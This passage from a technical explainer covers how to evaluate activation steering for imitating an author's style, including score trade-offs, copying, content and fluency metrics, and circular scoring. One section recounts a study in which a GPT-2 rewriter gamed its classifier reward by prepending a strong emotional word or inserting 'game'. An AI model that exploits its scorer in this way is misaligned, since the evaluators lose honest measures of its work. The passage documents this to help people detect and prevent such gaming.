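Simplicity is 0.94 at steering strengths of both 0.5 and 1.5, but fluency drops from 0.99 at 0.5 to 0.69 at 1.5. Someone who looked only at the target score could pick either strength. The safe range also depends on the model and the target. Larger models tolerated strong steering better. Steering toward toxic language, which the models had been trained to avoid, had little effect until the strength was high enough to wreck the text.

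### Curves and Pareto fronts

An evaluator can plot every score against steering strength instead of relying on a single strength. Tran and colleagues did this for their merged aspect vectors, using Llama 3.2 3B on rewritten Reddit posts. They measured style as the cosine similarity between the output and the target author's posts in several style embeddings. The table shows the results for two of these embeddings and the similarity in meaning between the output and the source post.

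| Strength | Style, embedding by Wegmann and colleagues | Style, LUAR | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.196 | 0.137 | 0.807 |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.910 |
| 0.4 | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.874 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.247 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.274 | 0.689 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.312 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 | 0.329 | 0.352 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.375 | 0.296 |

The style match peaks at a steering strength of 0.5 when measured with either the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues or StyleDistance. When measured with a third embedding, LUAR, it keeps rising up to 0.9, where most of the meaning is lost. An evaluator who used only LUAR would therefore choose the strongest steering available. It is unclear why mild steering kept more of the meaning than no steering.

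A setting is on the Pareto front if no other setting matches or beats it on every score and beats it on at least one. With the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues, only strengths of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are on the front. A strength of 0.6 is not, because 0.5 gives a better style match and preserves more of the meaning. With LUAR, every strength from 0.3 to 0.9 is on the front, because each increase improves the style match but loses some meaning. The Pareto front doesn't rank the settings on it, and which settings are on it depends on the scorer.

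Tran and colleagues then let a program pick a strength for each post. It rejects outputs that end in a repeated passage or never finish. Among the rest, it looks for the highest value of strength times output length, divided by a penalty that grows as the steered model's predictions drift from the unsteered model's. The search never uses a style score, so it can't exploit a weakness in one. It reached 0.480 on style and 0.694 on meaning. A fixed strength of 0.5 kept more of the meaning (0.761), so the search offers another tradeoff between style and meaning, although they describe it as better than every fixed strength. With their other model, Qwen3-4B, the search beat 0.5 on both measures.

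Comparing methods over a whole curve can also support a stronger claim than comparing them at any one point. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested each method at 14 steering strengths. More strength always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. The target concept's presence rose and then fell with steering at earlier layers, and mostly kept rising at later ones. One method, which trains its vector both to detect the concept and to steer toward it, gave the highest concept score at every level of relevance, so it was the best whatever trade-off a user preferred.

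Curves of target score against coherence often cross, so the ranking of methods can depend on the coherence level at which they are compared. Heyman and Vandeputte compare methods at a coherence score of 80 out of 100. For each method, they find two steering strengths that give coherence just above and just below 80, then interpolate the target score between them. On Qwen2.5-7B, with personality traits such as sycophancy as targets, a plain difference of averages scored 74.8 at that level, and a vector trained to make the target responses more probable scored 69.5. At the higher coherence that prompting reached, the order reversed, and the difference of averages scored 34.8 while the trained vector scored 51.8.

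The niece could choose the coherence level by having the same judge rate her aunt's held-out letters. She could then compare methods, each at the strength where its steered letters score about the same as her aunt's.

### Combining scores into one number

People who compare dozens of methods still want a single ranking. Suppose one method scores 0.9 for closeness to the target and 0.3 for coherence, and another scores 0.6 for both. Three common averages of two scores $a$ and $b$ are:

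$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{geometric} = \sqrt{ab}, \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean gives the methods the same score, because extra closeness makes up for lower coherence. The geometric and harmonic means both score the balanced method higher, the harmonic mean by a wider margin. Research on rewriting text in another style often uses the geometric mean of style, meaning and fluency, and AxBench uses the harmonic mean.

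In AxBench, a judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any scale scores 0 overall. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generate answers to ten instructions at every steering strength. They pick the best strength on five instructions and report the score on the other five.

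Taking the harmonic mean of each answer's scores before averaging across answers matters a lot, because averaging first can give a middling score to a method that produced no usable answers. Suppose one steered letter imitates the aunt's voice perfectly but makes no sense (2 for closeness, 0 for coherence), and another is sensible but written in flat chatbot prose (0 for closeness, 2 for coherence). Each letter has a harmonic mean of 0, so the method scores 0. If the evaluator averages first, closeness and coherence both come to 1, and so does their harmonic mean.

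A combined score can also rise while one of its parts falls. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that prompting beat every steering method they tried, with an average score of 0.894 against 0.239 for the plain difference of averages. Heyman and Vandeputte have since scored 0.871 and 1.120 on two Gemma models by steering at every layer, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The gains came from including the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction, so someone who needs relevant answers might still prefer prompting.

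The result depends on the scale of each part as well. The similarities in the Reddit table are plain cosines, which can be negative. For their main results, Tran and colleagues convert each cosine to a number between 0 and 1 with $(1+\cos)/2$. This is harmless when style stands alone, because the order stays the same. But it changes which strength has the highest geometric mean of style and meaning:

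| Style embedding | Best strength, plain cosine | Best strength, converted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Wegmann and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| LUAR | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The conversion compresses differences in style, so differences in meaning count for more. An evaluator could instead measure each part by how much of the gap between floor and ceiling it closes, which at least gives the scale a meaning. Readers whose priorities differ from the evaluator's can't use a combined score unless the part scores appear next to it.

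### Copying and length

Tran and colleagues tested their method on three collections. For Reddit, they paired 15 source authors with 15 target authors and rewrote 16 posts by each source author for each target, for a total of 3,600 rewrites. They also rewrote 100 longer pieces of writing and 1,496 tweets, with each tweet rewritten toward the style of a user represented by nine short texts. They compared the method with four kinds of prompting, two other steering methods, and TinyStyler, a model trained for this task.

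These are some of the Reddit results with Llama. Style is the converted LUAR similarity, and overlap is the wording the output shares with the exemplar.

| Method | Style | Meaning | Overlap with exemplar | Length, relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the exemplar | 0.849 | 0.293 | 0.591 | 23.45 |
| Prompt with a description of the exemplar's style | 0.636 | 0.541 | 0.092 | 11.93 |
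| One steering vector | 0.626 | 0.712 | 0.065 | 2.58 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.40 |
| Merged vectors for several aspects | 0.656 | 0.681 | 0.039 | 0.88 |

The first row is the copying prompt from the start of the report. The length column gives further evidence of copying, since the prompt's outputs are on average 23 times as long as the posts they are supposed to rewrite. The pattern was similar for tweets and longer pieces, where the prompt scored 0.826 and 0.811 on style with overlaps of 0.406 and 0.570. Tran and colleagues therefore leave these results out of the ranking.

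The remaining differences in style are small. With Qwen, the merged vectors had the highest LUAR score on all three collections, but led the next best method by only 0.005 on Reddit, 0.001 on tweets and 0.009 on longer pieces. Unsteered Llama output scored about 0.57 after conversion on the tuning data, which serves as a floor. There is no ceiling to compare against, so it isn't clear whether a score of 0.66 is nearly perfect or still poor.

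Overlap is also harder to read than it looks, because it depends on length. The usual version of the measure in the table, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the exemplar is 400 words long. A 400-word output that copies all of it scores 1, but a 20-word output that is one copied sentence scores 40/420, or about 0.10. An overlap of 0.039 is therefore weaker evidence against copying for short outputs than for long ones. The phrase overlap that Gupta and Ishihara used depends less on length because it compares single sentences.

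Length can distort style scores too. Tran and colleagues point out that a longer output gives a style embedding more material to match, and TinyStyler's outputs averaged 4.4 times the length of the source on Reddit and 2.3 times on tweets. They report the average length relative to the source, the share of outputs more than 10% longer, and the average change in either direction. With Llama on Reddit, the merged vectors had an average relative length of 0.88, but outputs differed in length from their sources by 41.5% on average, because long and short outputs largely cancelled out in the first figure.

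The niece's source may be a few bullet points, so comparing lengths with it would make little sense. She should compare the steered letters' lengths with those of her aunt's letters, or with the length she asked for if she wants longer letters than her aunt ever wrote.

Since the automatic scores were hard to interpret, Tran and colleagues also asked people to compare their Qwen outputs with TinyStyler's. They used the 70 Reddit items with the least text, and three people judged each. Of the 210 judgments, 25 were ties, and the merged vectors won 114 of the other 185 (61.6%, with a 95% interval from 53.3% to 69.7%). This is reasonable evidence that the merged vectors beat TinyStyler on short posts, which are also the kind of text TinyStyler was trained on. The comparison doesn't show whether either method is good, because nobody compared the outputs with a real post by the target author.

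GPT-4.1 judged all 5,196 comparisons and preferred the merged vectors more often than people did. It chose them in 71.2% of the decided cases on Reddit, 80.8% on tweets and 93.9% on longer pieces. TinyStyler's versions of the longer pieces were a third as long as the sources, which may partly explain the 93.9%.

Some individual outputs are more informative than the averages. One source post argued that the footballer Verratti was practically untouchable because he signed a new contract every year or so. The target author wrote casually, sometimes in capitals, and the output included "hes SIGNIN A EXTENR PSG WONT SELL 4 EVN 100M". It dropped "every year or so", and nobody, including the target author, uses the word "EXTENR". But a fluency judge that preferred correct English would also mark down genuine posts by many Reddit users. Coherence scores should therefore be compared with the scores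 the same judge gives the exemplars.

### Content scores when the wording should change

Evaluators usually measure content preservation by computing how similar the output is to the source. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) point out in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that similarity scores penalize changes that the new style requires as well as mistakes. The content score therefore tends to fall as the style changes more, and an output that copies the source word for word gets a perfect score.

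These scores had done well in earlier tests. On outputs from existing systems, BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, slightly better than the 0.64 of a prompted Llama 3 70B. Pauli and colleagues suspected that the scores did well because the successful rewrites in the data happened to stay close to the source. They built 500 test rewrites, two for each source sentence. One changed the style a lot and kept the content, and the other stayed close to the original wording but contained an error.

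For example, the source "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" had to become more positive. One version has the presidents strengthening important ties over lunch. The other has the Chinese president enjoying lunches with "the Brazilian first lady", which shares more words with the source but is false. People rated how well each rewrite preserved the content, and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.768, compared with about 0.10 in some of the style judgments discussed earlier). The correlations with their ratings were:

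| Content score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (a trained similarity score) | 0.29 |
| Pauli and colleagues' probability method, 8B model | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style change was requested | 0.82 |

They designed the test so that similar wording would point to the wrong answer, so these figures show that similarity scores can fail badly, but not how often they do. Still, the test resembles strong steering, which changes the wording heavily and introduces false facts at the same time. The meaning scores of Tran and colleagues also compare output and source without accounting for style, so a drop from 0.76 to 0.69 could reflect lost content or just a livelier style.

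The probability method in the table shows how a score can allow for style. For each word of the output, a model computes how probable the word is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \max\left(p_i^{\text{style}},\, p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\, p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of words. A word counts against the output only if none of the three instructions explains it. The method is weak on some tasks, with no correlation to people's ratings when the requested change was one of sentiment.

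Both this method and the Llama judge need someone to name the style, which the niece can't do. She could put her aunt's letters into the prompt instead, but then the model has to determine which of their features count as style. If a steered thank-you note adds that the roses are doing well, that counts as an invented fact unless talk of the garden is part of the target. The twenty letters don't show whether it is, so she should tell the judge which reading she has in mind.

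In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) had earlier tried to separate style from content. They scored style, content and naturalness separately on Yelp reviews rewritten from negative to positive or the reverse. To find the style words, they trained a classifier on the two kinds of review and listed the words with the largest weights, such as "worst" and "marvelous". When they hid those words from the people rating content, agreement among the raters rose from a kappa of 0.173 to 0.297.

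The same masking is risky for the letters. A classifier that compares the aunt's letters with those of people who never write about gardens would give "roses" a large weight, and the mask would then hide the content that should be checked. Using neighbours' letters about their gardens as the comparison would reduce the problem.

Mir and colleagues also found that all three models they studied traded the qualities off against one another, and recommended comparing models at specific points on the trade-off curves. Other researchers reported around the same time that style and content scores changed considerably when they retrained the same model, so a single run could rank the wrong system first. Trained steering vectors could have the same problem. Vectors built by averaging need no training run, but they still change with the exemplars used.

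### Perplexity and repetition

Many evaluators measure fluency with perplexity and treat a lower value as better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to word $i$ after reading the words before it. Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model soon predicts that a repeated phrase will continue. Suppose every word of an ordinary 50-word letter has a probability of 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 10. Now suppose steering makes the model write the same five-word phrase ten times. If the first five words have a probability of 0.1 each and the other 45 have 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.4. Judged by perplexity, the repetitive letter would be much more fluent than the ordinary one.

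The share of distinct word pairs makes the loop easy to detect. If the loop's five words all differ, the repetitive letter has 49 neighbouring pairs but only five distinct ones, or about 10%. Braun and colleagues report both measures, and they found that the share of distinct pairs fell along with fluency as rated by GPT-5 mini.

Perplexity also falls when prose becomes bland. A language model assigns low probability to phrases that only the aunt would use, so steered letters with lower perplexity than her genuine ones may have failed to capture her style. If the niece uses perplexity at all, the target should be the range found in her aunt's own letters. Mir and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody knew how well perplexity matched people's judgments of rewritten text. A judge model that rates fluency directly avoids the arithmetic problem, but it needs the same check against genuine letters.

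### What to report about a steering method

The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per steering strength, from zero up to a strength that clearly breaks the text. It needs separate columns for closeness to the target, coherence, content, overlap with the exemplars, and length. A row for genuine held-out letters gives the ceiling for every column except content, because none of those letters answers the same request. For content, the niece could write a few plain letters that meet the request and have the judge score them.

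The report also has to state the strength used for the main result, how it was chosen, and on what data, since a strength tuned on the scoring data will look better than it is. If the program picks a new strength for every output, readers need the spread of strengths and the number of outputs it rejected, because a method that rejects half its letters may still be useful, but not to someone who expects an answer every time.

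A combined score can go in the last column, with its formula and the scale of each part, but it shouldn't be the only column. In the experiments by Popp and colleagues, fine-tuning came closest to the target authors' style but produced the worst text, so its rank would depend heavily on how the scores were averaged.

Every reported number needs a confidence interval that reflects how the texts were collected. If nine of ten steered letters make sense, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Comparing two steering strengths on the same ten requests helps, because differences between the requests then cancel out.

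Large collections can have the opposite problem of intervals that are too narrow. GPT-4.1 preferred the merged vectors in 74.5% of the 5,196 pooled comparisons, and Tran and colleagues give an interval from 73.3% to 75.7%. The interval is calculated as if every comparison were independent, but 3,600 of them involve the same 15 target authors. If the method's success rate varied between authors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 15 authors would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many posts the researchers rewrote for each. Resampling whole authors instead of single comparisons gives an interval that accounts for this variation.

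## When the same examples define and score the target

Suppose the niece builds a steering vector from all twenty of her aunt's letters, trains a classifier on the same twenty, and tries fifty steering settings. She keeps the setting with the highest classifier score and reports that score. It will probably be high even if the steered letters sound nothing like her aunt, because she built the vector and the classifier from the same letters and used the score to choose the setting. This is circular scoring, which means scoring with exemplars, representations or scores that were also used to build or tune the steering.

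The steering and the scorer can share four things, which need different remedies:

| What they share | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same texts | The vector and the classifier both come from the same twenty letters | Score with letters held back from the start |
| The same source | The held-back letters come from the same gardening-club folder | Score with letters she wrote to other people |
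| The same representation or model | The steering aims at a point in a style embedding, and the score is the distance from that point | Score with a different embedding, or with readers |
| The same score | The niece picks the strength with the best score, then reports that score | Generate new outputs, and add a scorer that played no part in the choice |

Sharing a representation is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose the program adds $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to an activation $\mathbf{h}$, and the evaluator checks the result by measuring how far the activation at that layer points along $\mathbf{v}$:

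$$\frac{(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert} = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert} + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$$

The measurement rises by $\alpha\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$ whatever $\mathbf{v}$ is. A vector of random numbers would pass, even if the model wrote gibberish.

### What holding letters back removes

Holding letters back fixes the problem of shared texts but not the problem of a shared source. The simple model of a steering vector from earlier shows why. There, a vector built from $n$ letters is the sum of the target $\mathbf{t}$ (her voice), a confound $\mathbf{c}$ (the garden), and the average of what is peculiar to each letter. Suppose the scorer builds its own vector in the same way and takes the dot product of the two. If both vectors come from the same letters, and voice and garden point in perpendicular directions,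 the expected score is

$$\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of one letter's peculiarities. If the scorer uses other letters from the same folder, their peculiarities are unrelated to those in the steering vector, and the last term disappears. If it uses her letters on many subjects, the garden averages out too, and only $\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert^2$ is left.

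Here are the scores for a vector built from ten letters, with invented values of 1 for the voice, 4 for the garden and 20 for $\sigma^2$. The last column is for a vector that captured none of her voice.

| Letters used for scoring | Vector with her voice | Vector without her voice |
|---|---|---|
| The ten letters that built the vector | 7 | 6 |
| The other ten garden letters | 5 | 4 |
| Her letters on many subjects | 1 | 0 |

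Holding back ten letters lowers the score from 7 to 5. But a vector with none of her voice still scores 4 on those letters, since they are also about the garden. The small drop could therefore lead an evaluator to underestimate how much of the original score was circular.

Scoring on the letters used to build the vector is worst when there are few of them. With a single letter, the last term of the formula is 20, so the vector would score 25 against that letter, and 20 of the 25 would come from the letter's own details.

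### Why a high circular score is weak evidence

A high score supports the claim that steering hit the target only if a miss would probably have scored lower. The niece built or tuned the steering to raise some quantity, such as resemblance to the twenty letters in an embedding. That quantity depends on her aunt's voice, but also on the garden, the details of particular letters and the embedding's errors, so steering can raise it without capturing the voice. Circular scoring measures the same quantity, so steering that missed the voice would probably score high too, and a high score is weak evidence that it hit.

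Suppose good steering gets a high circular score 95% of the time and bad steering gets one 80% of the time. A high score then multiplies the odds that the steering is good by only 95/80, or about 1.2. A low score multiplies them by 5/20, or 0.25. A circular score is therefore more useful for rejecting settings than for approving them, because steering that fails such an easy test has probably missed the target.

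I think the earlier objection, that the exemplars are the target and so a score computed from them measures it directly, holds for anyone who stipulates a measure, such as a distance in the LUAR embedding, and reports the result in those words. It doesn't support a claim that the steered letters "sound like her". Tuning also remains a problem, because even if the score defines the target, the best score among fifty settings will usually overstate how often the chosen setting hits that target in future.

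### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain scans. A scanner records activity in up to about 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually pick a few of them to analyse. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called using the same data for both selection and analysis "double dipping".

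One of their demonstrations used brain scans of people judging either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers tried to work out from the brain activity which judgment a person was making and what kind of object was in the picture. They first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, then split the data into training and test halves. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time on both questions, where guessing would give 50%.

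The same analysis did equally well on random numbers. Selecting the voxels with data independent of the test half reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real data, accuracy at decoding which judgment people were making also fell to chance, while accuracy at decoding the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant. So one of the two original findings came entirely from double dipping, and the other was real but exaggerated.

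The researchers separated the training half from the test half properly, but only after the test half had influenced their choice of voxels. The niece would make the same mistake if she used all twenty letters to choose which layer to steer and then held back five for scoring.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also point out that a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 points perfectly, even when all the points come from the same distribution. Style embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions, so a simple classifier could perfectly separate the aunt's twenty letters from twenty of her neighbours' letters. It could do the same if the forty letters were split into two groups at random, so its accuracy on the letters it was trained on doesn't show whether the aunt's style differs from her neighbours'.

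Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little detail to tell. The distortion may often have been small, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that these papers' main claims were wrong. But they called circularity "the error that beautifies results", and that effect makes it attractive to authors and journals.

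In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that a related kind of circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies in one branch of the field over a decade. These studies presented existing knowledge as new discovery because they did not test their hypotheses against benchmark models that already included the known facts. Here, the known fact is that the letters are about a garden. The niece can use her neighbours' letters to build the benchmark, which would be steering that captures the garden and nothing else about the aunt.

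*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a less obvious version. Researchers find that a manipulation has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so they divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. Those that started low seem to become more active in response, but some of them started low by chance and would have risen anyway. An evaluator would make the same mistake by concluding that steering helps most on the requests where unsteered letters scored worst, because a second batch of unsteered letters would also score better on those requests. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one unsteered batch to choose the requests and the other to measure the improvement.

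### The best of fifty settings

Suppose the niece tries ten steering strengths at each of five layers, which makes fifty settings. She generates 100 letters at each setting and counts how many her classifier accepts. Suppose also that every setting has a true hit rate of 50%.

The measured rates will still differ by chance. With 100 letters, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The largest of fifty random draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting will score about 50 + 2.25 × 5, or 61%. In general, for $k$ equally good settings with a true rate of $p$ and $n$ outputs each:

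$$\text{expected best score} \approx p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws, 2.25 for fifty and 3.04 for five hundred.

| Settings tried | Outputs per setting | True hit rate | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 50% | 56% |
| 50 | 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 61% |
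| 50 | 1,000 | 50% | 54% |
| 500 | 100 | 50% | 65% |

A best score of 61 out of 100 from fifty settings could easily be chance. If the niece had tried only one setting, with a true rate of 50%, her chance of scoring at least 61 would have been under 2%. With fifty such settings, the best one scores at least 60 about three times in four.

Real settings differ, so tuning usually helps, but less than the winning score suggests. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, the best measured score will be about 66%, and that setting's true rate will be about 58%. The niece would report a gain of 16 points from tuning when the true gain was 8. Neighbouring strengths often produce similar letters, so fifty settings may behave like far fewer independent ones, which reduces the inflation. But unrecorded variations also count as settings tried, such as three wordings of the judge's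 prompt or two versions of the contrast set.

The remedy is to generate new letters with the setting that scored best and report only the new letters' score. AxBench does much the same with the second half of its instructions.

Another remedy is to choose the setting using something other than the reported score. Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider selection harmless if it couldn't influence the result in data with no real effect. Tran and colleagues come close to this because their search for a steering strength never uses a style score. But Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that a criterion that looks unrelated to the result can still bias it. For the letters, choosing the most coherent setting might also favour gentler steering, which would lower the scores for closeness to the aunt.

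### Generators that exploit the classifier

Scoring new outputs removes the effect of luck but not of a consistent mistake by the scorer. If the niece's classifier accepts any letter that mentions roses, it will also accept new letters that mention them. Tuning against such a classifier tends to favor outputs that it wrongly accepts.

In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) trained GPT-2 to rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and the reverse. They rewarded the model when a classifier assigned the rewritten review to the target class and when the rewrite kept the original meaning. Without additional rewards for fluent, natural text, the model learned to put one strongly emotional word at the start of a Yelp review and leave the rest almost unchanged.

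The scoring classifier found the wanted sentiment in 95.2% of these rewrites, but in only 58.4% after the researchers deleted the first word of each. The other automatic measures did not reveal the cheating. Compared with an earlier stage of training, the model had better accuracy (95.2% against 91.7%), better perplexity (353 against 392, where lower is better) and more overlap with human rewrites. The researchers then added a reward from a second classifier, trained to tell the model's outputs from real sentences. The repaired model's accuracy was 94.2%, and 88.2% without the first word.

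On Amazon reviews, the model learned to replace nouns with "game", a word that happens to appear 7,548 times in negative training reviews and 58 times in positive ones. It did so 291 times when it rewrote 500 positive reviews, while people who rewrote the same reviews used the word once. With this trick, the model reached an accuracy of 83.2%, against 62.2% for the version that the researchers preferred.

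Liu and colleagues used one type of classifier for the reward and another for scoring, but both had learned from the same reviews. The test was therefore not independent, and the trick worked on both.

A vector built by averaging is much less able to exploit the classifier in this way, because the niece tunes only its layer and strength. An optimiser that trains a vector against the classifier can adjust thousands of values to exploit it. With either kind of vector, she can copy the deletion test. If all her aunt's letters open with "My dear", she can remove the greetings from genuine and steered letters and score both again. If only the steered letters' scores collapse, their original scores came mostly from the greeting.

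In *STEER*, Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) trained a model to rewrite text into any of eleven styles, including Shakespeare, the Bible and song lyrics. They scored each rewrite automatically for style, fluency and similarity in meaning, then multiplied the three scores. They used this product both to select training examples and as the main measure of results. They also used the three separate scores as the reward during training. The model scored 34.3 on average, against 14.7 for GPT-3 with ten examples in its prompt. GPT-3 had not been trained on these scores, so the comparison favours their method.

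To check whether their model had learned to exploit the reward, Hallinan and colleagues scored it again with metrics not used in training, and report that these supported the main findings. They also had three experts rate 330 outputs for fluency and meaning. GPT-3 kept the meaning much better, and their own model won overall because of its much higher style score. The experts did not rate style, which Hallinan and colleagues left to the automatic classifier because they considered it too hard for untrained people to judge.

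### Conditioning on one embedding and scoring with another

The more recent *HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses different embeddings for steering and scoring. It rewrites short texts in the style of an author represented by a few sentences. The model predicts a point in the style embedding by Wegmann and colleagues and generates text toward that point. Shin, Jeon and colleagues score the results with another embedding, UAR, and did not let the competing methods use it either, so that none could optimise the measure directly. An earlier comparison by Tran and colleagues used the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues as one of its scorers. That embedding also guides TinyStyler, so the score may have favoured TinyStyler.

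The UAR score for style measures how much closer a rewrite moves to the target author:

$$\text{style} = \frac{\max\bigl(S(\text{output},\text{target}) - S(\text{source},\text{target}),\,0\bigr)}{1 - S(\text{source},\text{target})}$$

$S$ is the similarity of two sets of texts, from 0 to 1. A style score of 0 means the rewriting brought the text no closer to the author's own texts in this embedding, and 1 means the output is indistinguishable from them. The overall score combines style and meaning with a geometric mean.

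Shin and colleagues also tested a variant with reranking, in which the model writes five candidates and a program keeps the best one. The program measures style as closeness to the point that the model itself predicted. It probably weighs meaning as well, since the method it copies, TinyStyler's, selects training examples on a combined score of the same form. These are the results on Reddit posts:

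| Method | Style (UAR) | Meaning | Overall | People: style | People: meaning, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStyler | 0.122 | 0.626 | 0.399 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| TinyStyler, reranked | 0.122 | 0.730 | 0.436 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| HyperStyler | 0.152 | 0.578 | 0.418 | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| HyperStyler, reranked | 0.147 | 0.791 | 0.485 | 0.58 | 1.19 |

For the fifth column, people saw eight texts by the target author and chose whether the rewrite or the original source was more likely to be by that author. The column shows the share of 100 pairs in which at least two of three people chose the rewrite.

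Reranking raised the overall automatic score of both methods, but people's style ratings fell. This doesn't clearly show that quality dropped as the score rose. The whole gain came from the meaning score, and the automatic style score did not rise, so the two kinds of style score don't really conflict. Shin and colleagues don't mark either fall in the human ratings as significant. HyperStyler's fall is a net change of three pairs in a hundred, and the raters' agreement was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10).

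TinyStyler's meaning scores are more suspicious. The automatic score rose from 0.626 to 0.730, while human ratings fell from 1.16 to 1.10, though that drop is small and could be chance. If the reranker picks candidates with the same meaning score that the evaluation reports, this is the fifty-settings problem with five candidates for every text, and the reported score would rise even if the candidates were equally good.

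### Classifiers that learned from the generator's training texts

Separate embeddings may not be independent if they were trained on the same texts. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* presents one method for both identifying the author of a passage and imitating an author. The researchers first train a language model on plain factual statements extracted from the authors' books, to find directions in its activations that carry content. They then train it on the books with those directions removed, so that it has to rely more on style.

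The imitation score averages the verdicts of six classifiers, each of which picks one of thirty authors from Project Gutenberg. Four of the six use the EDITORS method and learned from the same training passages as the imitating model. One of those four starts from the same underlying model, Llama. The imitating model also reuses the content directions found for attribution.

The next table shows how often each classifier identified the right author. The comparison is with StyleTunedLM, which trains a model on an author's books without removing anything.

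| Classifier | Genuine passages from unseen books | EDITORS imitations | StyleTunedLM imitations | EDITORS lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDITORS, Llama | 82.3% | 59.3% | 56.6% | 2.8 |
| EDITORS, Gemma | 65.1% | 60.2% | 58.1% | 2.1 |
| EDITORS, Phi-4 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 52.1% | 3.1 |
| EDITORS, Mistral | 73.0% | 56.1% | 55.1% | 1.0 |
| STAR | 53.3% | 40.9% | 35.6% | 5.3 |
| BertAA | 42.8% | 67.2% | 62.9% | 4.3 |

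There is no sign that the four related classifiers are biased towards EDITORS. Its lead averages 2.2 points on those classifiers (the first four rows) and 4.8 points on the two from other researchers, whereas such a bias would make its lead larger on the related ones.

The BertAA row shows a different problem. BertAA recognised 67% of the imitations but only 43% of the genuine passages, probably because the researchers split the books by title. The genuine test passages come from books the classifier has never seen, while the imitating model learned from the same books as the classifier. Its imitations may reproduce those books' characters and settings, which the classifier would recognise. StyleTunedLM's imitations, which come from a model trained on the same books, show the same pattern. Splitting by title therefore makes the test of genuine passages fair, but it doesn't prevent the generator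 and the classifier from learning from the same books.

The researchers also scored a second set of imitations, written to match one-sentence summaries, with two style embeddings from other groups. EDITORS came first again, with 22.7% on StyleDistance and 19.5% on the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues, against 17.3% and 14.6% for the best rival. This is useful but limited support, because the embeddings identified the right author for only 11.7% and 5.0% of genuine passages, where guessing gives 3.3%. The order of the other methods also changed. On the six classifiers, StyleTunedLM was far ahead of StoryTrans (44.3% against 13.4%), but on StyleDistance it was slightly behind (7.8% against 9.4%).

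### Random vectors and placebo targets

Controls can expose circularity that the evaluator has not thought of. The simplest control is to steer with a random vector scaled to the same length as the real one. Adding any vector to a model's activations may make its prose shorter or less polished, and that change might raise the score.

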